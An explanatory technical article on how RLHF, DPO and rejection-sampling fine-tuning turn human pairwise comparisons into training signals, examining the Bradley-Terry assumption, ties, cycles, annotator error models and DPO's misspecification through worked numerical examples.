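# Human preference assumptions in RLHF, DPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

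## What do the three methods do with human comparisons?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The model can then continue almost any passage, but little in that training favours a helpful answer over an evasive or false one. Developers therefore add a later stage in which people pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its usual form, fits a scoring network to these choices and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the choices themselves, without a separate scoring network. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the scoring network to select training text. The model writes several answers to each prompt and is then trained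 only on the ones that score best.

The approach began with Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips from these tasks, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a network to the answers and used its output as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. The experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied the same idea to GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT.

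Simpler procedures appeared in 2023. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own best-scored samples, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed both reinforcement learning and the separate reward model. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) describes training chat models with several rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning and adding reinforcement learning late. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) introduced a related method for machine translation.

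### One recorded choice

An annotator might see the prompt "Why does the moon look bigger near the horizon?" with two responses, each a complete answer. Response A explains that the effect is an illusion and that the moon's disc stays the same size in photographs. Response B explains, wrongly, that the atmosphere magnifies the moon like a lens. The annotator picks A. Most training code records this comparison as the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, with no field for the annotator's reasons.

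Projects collect these records in different ways. For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time, which takes less time per comparison because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. A language model can also be the judge, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now contain a strong model's verdicts.

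To learn from a choice, a method needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers A. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters: scores of 1 and 0 make the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. (What the rule implies about annotators is a larger matter, which the next section takes up.)

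### Reward-model RLHF

Training usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They keep one copy frozen as the reference model, π_ref, and train another copy, called the policy, π. The name "policy" comes from reinforcement learning and refers here to the model as a probability distribution over responses, so π(A) is the probability that the policy writes exactly response A to the moon prompt.

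The first stage fits the reward model, a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response. Suppose it initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this predicts a 40% chance that the annotator picks A. The annotator picked A, so the loss is the negative logarithm of that chance, about 0.91. A training step reduces the loss by raising A's score relative to B's. If the scores later reach 1.1 for A and 0.1 for B, the predicted chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Training makes these adjustments over the whole set of comparisons, so the model also learns to score responses no annotator has seen.

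After that, A and B are no longer used. In the second stage, the policy receives the moon prompt, or any other prompt, and writes a new response C, which the reward model scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then updates the policy to make responses with better-than-expected reward more probable, and the updated policy samples again. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts with human rankings for the first stage and 31,000 prompts with no human labels for the second.

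The policy does not receive the raw score. Training subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

reward for C = r(x, C) − β log( π(C) / π_ref(C) ).

Suppose C scores 1.5 and the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write it. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.14, which leaves 1.36. With β = 1, the penalty is 1.39, which leaves 0.11. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm in this formula is the KL divergence from the reference model, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved. For example, if the policy dropped responses that made up half of the reference model's probability and wrote the rest in their old proportions, the divergence would be 0.69 nats. The second stage therefore maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two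 reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from the same policy, reference model and comparison, but it has one stage. In place of a reward model's output it puts a quantity computed from the policy itself,

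implicit score of A = β log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ),

and inserts this into the same Bradley-Terry loss. (The derivation belongs to a later section. It rests on the form of the policy that solves the KL-penalised problem above.) *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint survives here only implicitly, through the reference model in the denominator.

At the start of training on the moon prompt, the policy and reference model are identical, so both implicit scores are zero and the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is 50%. The update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current prediction is. The weight is proportional to 0.5 at the start and to 0.27 once the gap between the implicit scores reaches 1. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1 requires the ratio π/π_ref for A to be about 22,000 times the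 ratio for B. Because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens, this is an average change of only about 2.5% per token across two answers of 200 tokens each.

DPO never samples from the policy. It trains the policy directly on A and B, whereas RLHF with a reward model uses them only to train the reward model. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of A and B, so it can fall even as the policy becomes less likely to write A, as long as B's log-probability falls more. Lambert describes this as common in practice and says its exact impact is not well known.

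Rafailov and colleagues intended the pairs to come from the reference model. For the common case in which someone reuses a public dataset from an unknown source, they propose first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also uses a reward model, fitted to the comparisons in the same way as in RLHF. For the moon prompt, the current model writes, say, ten responses. The reward model scores them, and developers add the top-scoring one to a training set and discard the rest. After doing this for many prompts, they fine-tune the model on the selected responses as though people had written them. They may then repeat the process with the fine-tuned model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 10 to 30 as the typical number of responses sampled per prompt.

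The selection step discards the size of the scores, so a response that wins by 0.01 enters the training set on equal terms with one that wins by 3. Dong and colleagues see this as an advantage because the result no longer depends on the reward model's scale. The basic procedure also contains no β, though they offer the option of subtracting a KL penalty from each score before ranking.

*Llama 2* classes both rejection sampling and PPO as RLHF, so the label "RLHF" on a model does not show which one its developers used. According to the paper, rejection sampling draws many responses per prompt, while PPO draws one. PPO also draws each sample from a policy updated in the previous step, while a round of rejection sampling draws every sample from one fixed model. The Llama 2 team acknowledges that repeated rounds of rejection sampling weaken this contrast.

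ReST keeps every sample that scores above a threshold, rather than only the best one for each prompt. In what Gulcehre and colleagues call the Grow step, the model writes many translations of each source sentence. The Improve steps then fine-tune the model on the translations that score above a cut-off, which rises with each step (0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and so on, on a scale from 0 to 1). If all of a prompt's new samples fall short, none of them are used, whereas best-of-ten selection takes one from every prompt. The scores need not come from human choices. *Beyond Human Data* runs the same loop of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning on tasks such as mathematics, where a check of the answer replaces the reward model.

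### Three things called "rejection sampling"

The term causes real confusion, because it covers procedures with different outcomes.

Using best-of-n at inference time leaves the model unchanged. For each prompt, the system generates n responses and shows the user the one the reward model scores highest, which takes n times the compute of generating one. Fine-tuning on the best samples does the extra sampling during training instead, to try to make the model itself produce better responses. Gulcehre and colleagues combined the two by applying best-of-n to models trained with ReST. Their best ReST model with fewer than 10 samples matched the supervised model with 200.

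Rejection sampling is an older statistical technique for drawing from a distribution that one can evaluate but not sample directly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) brought it into preference training in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. To sample from the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, they draw a response from the reference model and accept it with probability exp( (r − r_max) / β ), where r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. At β = 0.5, the value in their main experiments, a response that scores 1 below r_max has a 14% chance of acceptance. At β = 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. As β goes to zero, only the top-scored response is accepted, so Liu and colleagues treat best-of-n selection as a limiting case of their method that relies entirely on the reward model. They also use the accepted responses differently,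 by having the reward model label pairs of them and then fitting the policy to those pairs with a DPO-style loss.

### Where an assumption can enter

An assumption about the people who compare, or about what training can make of their choices, can enter at four places.

- How a choice reflects value. Bradley-Terry is one rule among several possible ones. Christiano and colleagues modified it by assuming that 10% of answers are random, on the ground that people go on making some errors even when one option is far better. The Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss, so that a "significantly better" verdict demands a wider score gap than a "slightly better" one.
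- How many people become one score. InstructGPT's training labellers, from a team of about 40 contractors, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, yet the reward model gives each response a single number. Ouyang and colleagues say plainly that the procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.
- Which policy the method aims at, meaning the one it would reach with unlimited data, capacity and optimisation. A KL-penalised method spreads probability according to scores and β. The ideal solution in *RAFT* puts all of it on the single top-scored response to each prompt.
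- What the data and the model must be able to express. Dong and colleagues assume, for simplicity, a model powerful enough to produce the best response to every prompt. Liu and colleagues object to DPO that its pairs seldom come from the policy it is trying to estimate. And one Llama 2 version, which trained only on samples from its immediate predecessor, got worse at rhyming poems; the team then brought back top samples from all earlier rounds.

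When two methods yield different models, the cause may lie in any of these four places or elsewhere. Gulcehre and colleagues compared PPO with ReST on German-to-English translation, using a similar amount of training data for each. PPO reached an average reward of 71.6, barely above the supervised model's 70.9, while ReST with one Grow step and four Improve steps reached 77.8. A reward model was used in place of human judges throughout, so the rule that turns choices into scores is unlikely to explain the six-point gap between PPO and ReST. The gap might instead come from the target policy, the number of passes over the data, or a PPO run that needed better tuning.

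## What does reward-model RLHF assume about the people who compare?

Fitting the reward model in RLHF assumes that annotators choose in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, an assumption that comparison data can refute. Maximising the reward model's average score also assumes that the fitted scores are amounts of value that can sensibly be averaged, which comparison data cannot establish.

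### What the formula rules out

Bradley-Terry is easiest to read in odds. If annotators pick A over B with probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the formula is equivalent to

log( p / (1 − p) ) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Each response to a prompt therefore has a single score, which stays the same whichever response it is compared with. This assumption fails if annotators like an answer next to a curt one but dislike it next to a warm one. The odds of preferring A to B also cannot depend on what else the annotator has seen, which psychologists call the Luce choice rule. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) call it a reasonable hypothesis, but say that the right choice of rule is "essentially an empirical question". Developers who split a ranking of nine responses into 36 pairs rely on the Luce rule, because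 the annotator never saw any of those pairs alone.

Odds also multiply along a chain. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the odds that A beats C must be 9 to 1, or 90%. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are impossible, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out. The formula excludes much more than cycles. If people choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 75% of the time, their order is consistent but they still break the rule.

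Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition: every response must have a positive weight, exp r, such that the odds of one response being preferred to another equal the ratio of their weights. Human choices are not guaranteed to meet this condition. Data meet it automatically if someone draws the winning response from one source and the losing response independently from another, such as a "good" and a "bad" generator for synthetic data.

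When the condition fails, training still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit minimises the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. So the scores depend on which pairs someone decided to collect. For the three 75% preferences above, the best fits are:

| Pairs collected | Fitted gap, A to C | Predicted chance that A beats C |
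| --- | --- | --- |
| A–B and B–C only, equally often | 2.20 | 90% |
| All three, equally often | 1.51 | 82% |
| All three, with A–C ten times as common as each of the others | 1.16 | 76% |

The people are the same in every row.

Only score gaps matter, and annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so even perfect data determine scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt. The data therefore give no direct reason to think that a 3 on one prompt is as good as a 3 on another. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the reward "scale-free" because only differences matter, but this is a slip, since doubling every score would turn a 73% prediction into an 88% one.

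### Agreement read as size

Because the score gap is the log of the odds, a reward model treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences. A 60% majority gives a gap of 0.41, a 75% majority gives 1.10, a 90% majority gives 2.20 and a 99% majority gives 4.60. If 99% of annotators reject one response for an obvious spelling mistake and 60% reject another for a subtle legal error, the gap for the spelling mistake is about eleven times as large.

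One way to justify the conversion is to suppose that annotators perceive the true utility gap plus random noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry follows if the noise has a logistic distribution with scale 1. Fixing the scale is partly a convention, because the data reveal only the product of the utility gap and choice sharpness (how reliably a person's choices follow utility). If annotators had the same values but half the choice sharpness, the estimated gaps would be half as large. The substantive assumption is that the noise has the same distribution for every pair of responses, whether the task is writing a sonnet or doing long division.

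Other error models give different reward gaps for the same choice frequencies. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, so the error rate cannot fall below 5%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a similar formula for language models' choices, with the share of random answers as a free parameter. Suppose that annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and D to E 94% of the time. Plain Bradley-Terry gives gaps of 2.20 and 2.75. With 10% random answers, the gaps become 2.83 and 4.49. The order is the same, but the second preference now looks much stronger than the first. The frequencies for these two pairs are not enough to determine which error model is right.

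### The policy that training aims at

The reinforcement-learning stage turns these gaps into probabilities. For a single prompt, it looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) turns the bracket into

−β log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so divide them by their sum, Z, and call the result π*:

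π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*, the target policy of reward-model RLHF. The arbitrary constant per prompt does not change π*, because it multiplies every term and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

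Combining the target with Bradley-Terry gives a direct route from human choices to model behaviour. If annotators prefer A to B with probability p, then

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] × [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β).

If annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time and β = 0.5, the human odds are 3, the exponent is 2, and training should multiply the reference model's odds by 9. If the reference model wrote A and B equally often, the target policy writes A nine times for every B. At β = 1 the factor is 3, so the policy would reproduce the annotators' split. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 59,000, so the policy would almost always write A, even though annotators prefer it only 75% of the time.

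The same exponent applies to errors in the scores. In the table above, the fitted gap between A and C was 2.20, 1.51 or 1.16, depending on which pairs were collected. With β = 0.5, the target policy multiplies the odds of A over C by 81, 21 or 10. Using only the observed 75% preference for A over C would have given a factor of 9.

### Scores as amounts of value

Maximising an average score makes sense only if a gap of 2 is worth twice a gap of 1. Suppose a user asks for the dose of a medicine. Response A gives the right dose, response B gives no figure and points to the leaflet, and response C gives ten times the right dose. Annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time. They also prefer B to C 90% of the time, because a few do not check the number. Bradley-Terry assigns equally spaced scores of 2.2, 0 and −2.2.

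Suppose the model is unsure of the dose, so that a confident answer is A half the time and C half the time. Guessing then has an average score of zero, the same as B. If the model is 51% sure, guessing has the higher average score. Hardly anyone who compared the consequences would prefer the guess, but nobody asked the annotators to compare a safe answer with a gamble. Their choices between B and C reflected how easily they noticed an overdose, and when the scores are averaged, that ease counts as a measure of how bad an overdose is.

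In von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, preferences between outcomes that are certain give only an order, and preferences between gambles are needed to give utilities a numerical size. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) apply this to reward learning with a small example. A safe action yields 0, and a risky one yields either a loss of 10 or a win, with equal chances. A person who compares the outcomes without error will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is the better choice only if the win is worth 11.

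Noisy choices contain more information than that, which is the best argument for treating the scores as amounts. If people make more mistakes when less is at stake, we can infer the relative sizes of the gaps from their error rates. But this requires knowing how errors depend on the stakes, which we cannot learn from choice frequencies alone. Let r be the fitted scores and g any increasing function. People whose true utilities are g(r), and whose error rates depend on r, will produce the same choice frequencies as people whose utilities are r. More data of the same kind will not distinguish the two groups. That would require other evidence, such as choices between gambles or evidence about why people err.

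Dumoulin and colleagues interpret reward models without any notion of value. If annotators follow the Luce rule, exp r is proportional to what they call the annotator's implicit preference distribution, which the reward model estimates. In a toy simulation, they drew 32,768 pairs of points on a line, generated choices from a two-humped distribution, and recovered its shape from the trained reward. A developer could then train the language model to match the distribution instead of maximising an expected value. This interpretation still assumes that people choose by the Luce rule, and they also find that a wrong assumption about annotators can produce badly tuned models. One such case, discussed in a later section, is when annotators want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when choices depend on something the learner cannot see, the scores rank responses by their average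 chance of winning and not by expected utility, a result summarised in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026).

### Agreement and ties

The agreement rate, the most common statistic about annotators, is a poor test of these assumptions. If every pair had the same score gap and labellers erred independently, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would imply that each picks the better response 84% of the time, a score gap of about 1.6. But the same agreement rate would also arise if labellers were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, or if they had any of many mixtures of stable personal tastes. Distinguishing these explanations requires repeated judgements of the same pairs, ideally by the same people as well as by different ones.

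Ties are a clearer problem because the formula gives them no probability. Chatbot Arena-style platforms, where users vote on answers from two anonymous models, let people declare a tie. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) notes that plain Bradley-Terry handles only wins and losses, so ranking with ties needs a weighted version. When comparisons are collected for training, people often have to pick one answer instead.

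Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what forcing does. They start from a 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry in which

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [ exp r(A) + θ exp r(B) ],

with θ at least 1, and the probability left over after A's and B's wins goes to ties. They then assume that an annotator who sees a tie but must choose picks at random. Take a true gap of 1 and θ = 3. About 48% of annotators prefer A, 11% prefer B, and the rest see a tie. Split the ties evenly and A wins 68% of forced choices, from which a reward model learns a gap of 0.77. The loss never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), or 0.51 here, so large gaps survive nearly intact while small ones shrink by about a quarter. At β = 0.5, the target policy would multiply the odds of A by 4.6, where the true gap called for 7.4.

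It is harder to say whether annotators see many ties. As evidence that they do, the paper cites ten reward models, trained by other researchers on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, that gave the two responses in many pairs nearly equal scores. One such pair, two near-identical questions about what kind of running programme the user wants, does look like a tie. In another, one response lists themes of *Oliver Twist* and the other rambles about poverty, so the near-equal scores could just as well be a failure of the reward models. The paper also finds that the extended formula trains better models, but language models labelled the ties in its training data because human datasets with ties were scarce, so this finding does not test the formula on ties reported by people.

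### Cycles

The evidence on intransitive choice has the same weakness. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain cycles, but they give no rate. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built datasets of 216 to 363 cyclic cases by switching criteria between comparisons, for example judging A against B on honesty and B against C on helpfulness. That shows only how a cycle could arise in someone whose attention shifts. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measured a rate of 10.8%, but the judge was Llama-3-8B. None of these works counts cycles in people's own choices between responses, so they leave open how often human annotators violate the formula's assumption of transitivity.

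### What annotators are comparing

The best human test concerns a different part of the assumption, the quantity that goes into the formula. The standard assumption is that people comparing two clips of an agent acting respond to the rewards collected during each clip, the "partial return". Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond instead to regret, which is how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has the lower regret.

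The researchers tested this with subjects from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move had a small cost. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After the researchers removed people who failed a comprehension check or preferred hitting the sheep, 1,812 choices from 50 subjects remained. Because the researchers had set the payoffs, they could compute both partial return and regret exactly, which is impossible with chatbot answers, and put each into the same logistic formula.

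On held-out choices, random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69. The partial-return model achieved 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they assigned (geometric) average probabilities of 54% and 57% to the choices people actually made. The difference is real but modest, and neither model predicts individual choices well. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 choices, reward functions fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With larger sets, both models always led to near-optimal driving, but the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model. Without that data, the partial-return model led to worse performance than driving at random.

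People can also learn to choose differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained subjects to judge by partial return or by regret, and the subjects' choices came to closely follow the model they had learned. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant in some settings but not others. In a follow-up, training did not carry over to a new task for one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue. People's choices thus depend partly on the instructions they receive, so developers who write annotation guidelines influence how well their own assumption fits.

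For language models, the distinction between regret and partial return mostly disappears, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. Two answers to one prompt start from the same point, so if the conversation ends there, both models give the same prediction. The distinction matters again in longer conversations. For example, a clarifying question supplies no information by itself, so an annotator who prefers it is judging where the conversation will go. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that the scores behind systems such as ChatGPT make more sense if each one measures how a response compares with the best available, with its consequences already included. This changes how the scores are interpreted but not the training code. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as adding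 the reward so far to the value they expect later, and *SP3O* (2026) proposes a rule between partial return and regret.

### When the right order is enough

One reply to these doubts is that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which is true for some uses. Best-of-n at inference time returns the same response under any scores that preserve the order within a prompt. So does a policy that always gives the top-scored response, the case Knox and colleagues consider when they show that greedy choice works under either meaning of the score. Some forms of rejection-sampling fine-tuning also need only the order, as a later section explains. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, a common check on reward models, measures only whether the order is right.

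The KL-penalised policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1 and a reference model that writes each equally often, the target policy writes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the top score rises to 10, the policy writes the first response more than 99.9% of the time, though the order has not changed.

Tuning β can correct a distortion that is the same on every prompt, but not one that varies from prompt to prompt. If every score is twice as large as it should be, doubling β restores the same target policy, and a developer who tunes β by looking at results will correct the error without knowing it. But suppose better answers matter equally on two prompts, one about arithmetic and one about grief, and annotators are twice as reliable on arithmetic, so that the score gap is 2 on arithmetic and 1 on grief. At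 β = 0.5, the odds of the better answer rise by a factor of 55 on arithmetic and 7 on grief, so training changes the model more where people find it easier to agree.

Knowing how responses rank within each prompt is also not enough for any use that combines scores across prompts or turns. A fixed quality threshold, like the one in ReST, applies one cutoff to scores from different prompts, but the human data don't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. Summing scores over a conversation has the same problem. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes none of the predicted preferences between clips of equal length, but it makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy. A chatbot trained on summed scores could similarly learn to prolong conversations or cut them short,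 depending on a constant that annotators didn't choose.

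## Does DPO make the same assumption?

DPO makes the same assumption about annotators as reward-model RLHF, because its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy in place of the reward model. It also assumes that the policy, the language model being trained, can express the scores behind the annotators' choices. Most of the recent dispute over whether the two methods are "equivalent" concerns this second assumption or what happens when data are limited.

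### From the target policy to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the target policy of the KL-penalised problem,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

RLHF takes the scores as given and looks for the policy. DPO solves the same equation for the score:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two scores, so it cancels:

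P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log( π*(A)/π_ref(A) ) − β log( π*(B)/π_ref(B) ) ).

Since π* is unknown, DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ( β log( π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ) ).

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this change of variables loses no generality if the policy can be any distribution. Adding a suitable constant to all the scores for a prompt always puts them in the form β log(π/π_ref). In the earlier example, three equally likely responses have scores 2, 1 and 0, and with β = 1 the target policy produces them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The implicit scores of that policy are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, which have the same gaps between them as the original scores.

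The derivation also carries over the assumption that scores are amounts of value. DPO starts from the target policy that maximises an average score, even though its code never averages scores. In the medicine dose example, where both majorities were 90%, DPO would therefore raise the odds of the leaflet over the overdose by the same factor as the odds of the right dose over the leaflet.

### When the two methods share a target

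Suppose annotators follow Bradley-Terry, every relevant pair of responses has been compared many times, and both the reward model and the policy can express any set of scores. The reward model then recovers the true score differences, and reinforcement learning uses them to reach π*. DPO reaches the same π* in one training stage.

If Bradley-Terry is false, the two methods still arrive at the same wrong answer, because they minimise the same loss on the same comparisons over the same possible score gaps. With an unrestricted policy, DPO's fitted gaps would then depend on which pairs are in the dataset, just as a reward model's do.

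In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of failure by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of responses. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds are score gaps, which always sum to zero around a triangle. The three 75% preferences in the previous section (A over B, B over C and A over C) instead give 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.10 = 1.10. Their measure, triangle-curl, is the average square of this sum over random triples, and it is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. Under extra boundedness conditions, they prove that DPO's loss must exceed the best achievable loss by at least an amount proportional to triangle-curl, however large the network.

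The requirement for data on every relevant pair is easier to overlook. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time, β = 1, and nobody ever compares C with anything. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy writes A three times for every B. A policy that writes them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time achieves this, and so does one that writes them 3%, 1% and 96% of the time. A reward model has no direct evidence about C either, but in RLHF the policy samples C during training, the reward model scores it, and the KL penalty discourages a jump to 96%. (Not every pair needs its own data, because Bradley-Terry odds multiply along a chain.)

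### Unanimous comparisons

If every annotator prefers A to B, the odds are infinite, and so is the best-fitting score gap, as Wills and colleagues note. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it never reaches zero. DPO can keep widening the gap only by raising the odds of A over B relative to the reference model, until the policy never produces B. β is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model, but no value of β sets a limit for such a pair, although with a larger β a given gap requires a smaller change in the policy.

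Most preference datasets contain only one verdict per pair, so their pairs are usually unanimous by default. Even with three independent annotators, all three will agree 44% of the time if the true preference is 75%. In practice, the fitted gaps stay finite because developers stop training early and because many pairs share the same network parameters.

Fitting a reward model to the same pair also makes the gap grow without limit, so in principle RLHF has the same problem. However, RLHF developers can stop fitting the reward model while its scores are moderate and then choose β separately, whereas in DPO, fitting the preferences and training the policy are the same step. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fisch and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO's implicit scores tend towards infinity and often leave even the preferred responses with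 almost no probability. A variant called IPO changes the loss to stop this growth, and a later section compares it with DPO.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Suppose DPO training lowers the probability of A from 10% to 5% and that of B from 10% to 0.5%. The odds of A over B have risen from 1 to 10, so the loss has fallen. But the policy now produces A half as often, and 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

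A drop in the preferred response's probability isn't always a fault. Under the target policy, a response gains probability only if its score exceeds β log Z, a kind of average score for the reference model's responses that gives more weight to high scores. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, this threshold is 1.31. The middle response falls from 33% to 24%, although annotators prefer it to the bottom response 73% of the time. The better of two poor answers should become rarer if the model can write a good one. The drop is a problem when no comparison supports the responses that gain probability, as with C above.

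Wills and colleagues show what a low DPO loss guarantees about contextual preference accuracy, which is how often the policy raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference model. The accuracy falls short of its best achievable value by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. For example, if the average loss is within 0.01 of the best achievable, the accuracy is within about 14 percentage points of its best. A policy with perfect accuracy by this measure can still write both responses less often than the reference model does, or write the rejected one more often than the preferred one.

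### A policy that cannot express the scores

A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so it cannot set the probability of each response separately. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this restriction can leave DPO with only the closest fit the policy can express, even with unlimited Bradley-Terry data and perfect optimisation. As with a reward model, that fit depends on the mix of comparisons.

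Their example has one prompt and three responses, Best, Middle and Worst, with rewards 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable parameter θ and generates the responses in the proportions e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. At θ = 0 it matches the reference model, which generates each response equally often, so its average reward is 2. Raising θ makes Middle more likely and Best less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely than Worst.

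DPO's implicit score gap between Middle and Worst is βθ. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between these two. Their true gap is 1, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. With β = 10, this gives θ = 0.1. The policy now writes Middle 36.7% of the time, Worst 33.2% and Best 30.1%. Training has made Best rarer and lowered the average reward to 1.97, even though everyone who supplied the comparisons likes Best most.

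RLHF with an accurate reward model does better because it asks how θ affects the average reward. Near the reference model, θ only trades Middle against Best, so the solution depends on the gap between those two:

θ ≈ ( r(Middle) − r(Best) ) / 2β = −1/20 = −0.05.

The average reward rises to 2.02. It cannot fall below 2 in this procedure, since leaving the policy at the reference model is always an option and costs no penalty. DPO's answer, by contrast, depends on the mix of comparisons:

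| Method and comparisons (β = 10) | θ | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, almost all Middle–Worst | 0.10 | 1.97 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.04 | 2.01 |
| DPO, almost all Middle–Best | −0.05 | 2.02 |
| DPO, almost all Best–Worst | −0.20 | 2.07 |
| RLHF with accurate scores | −0.05 | 2.02 |

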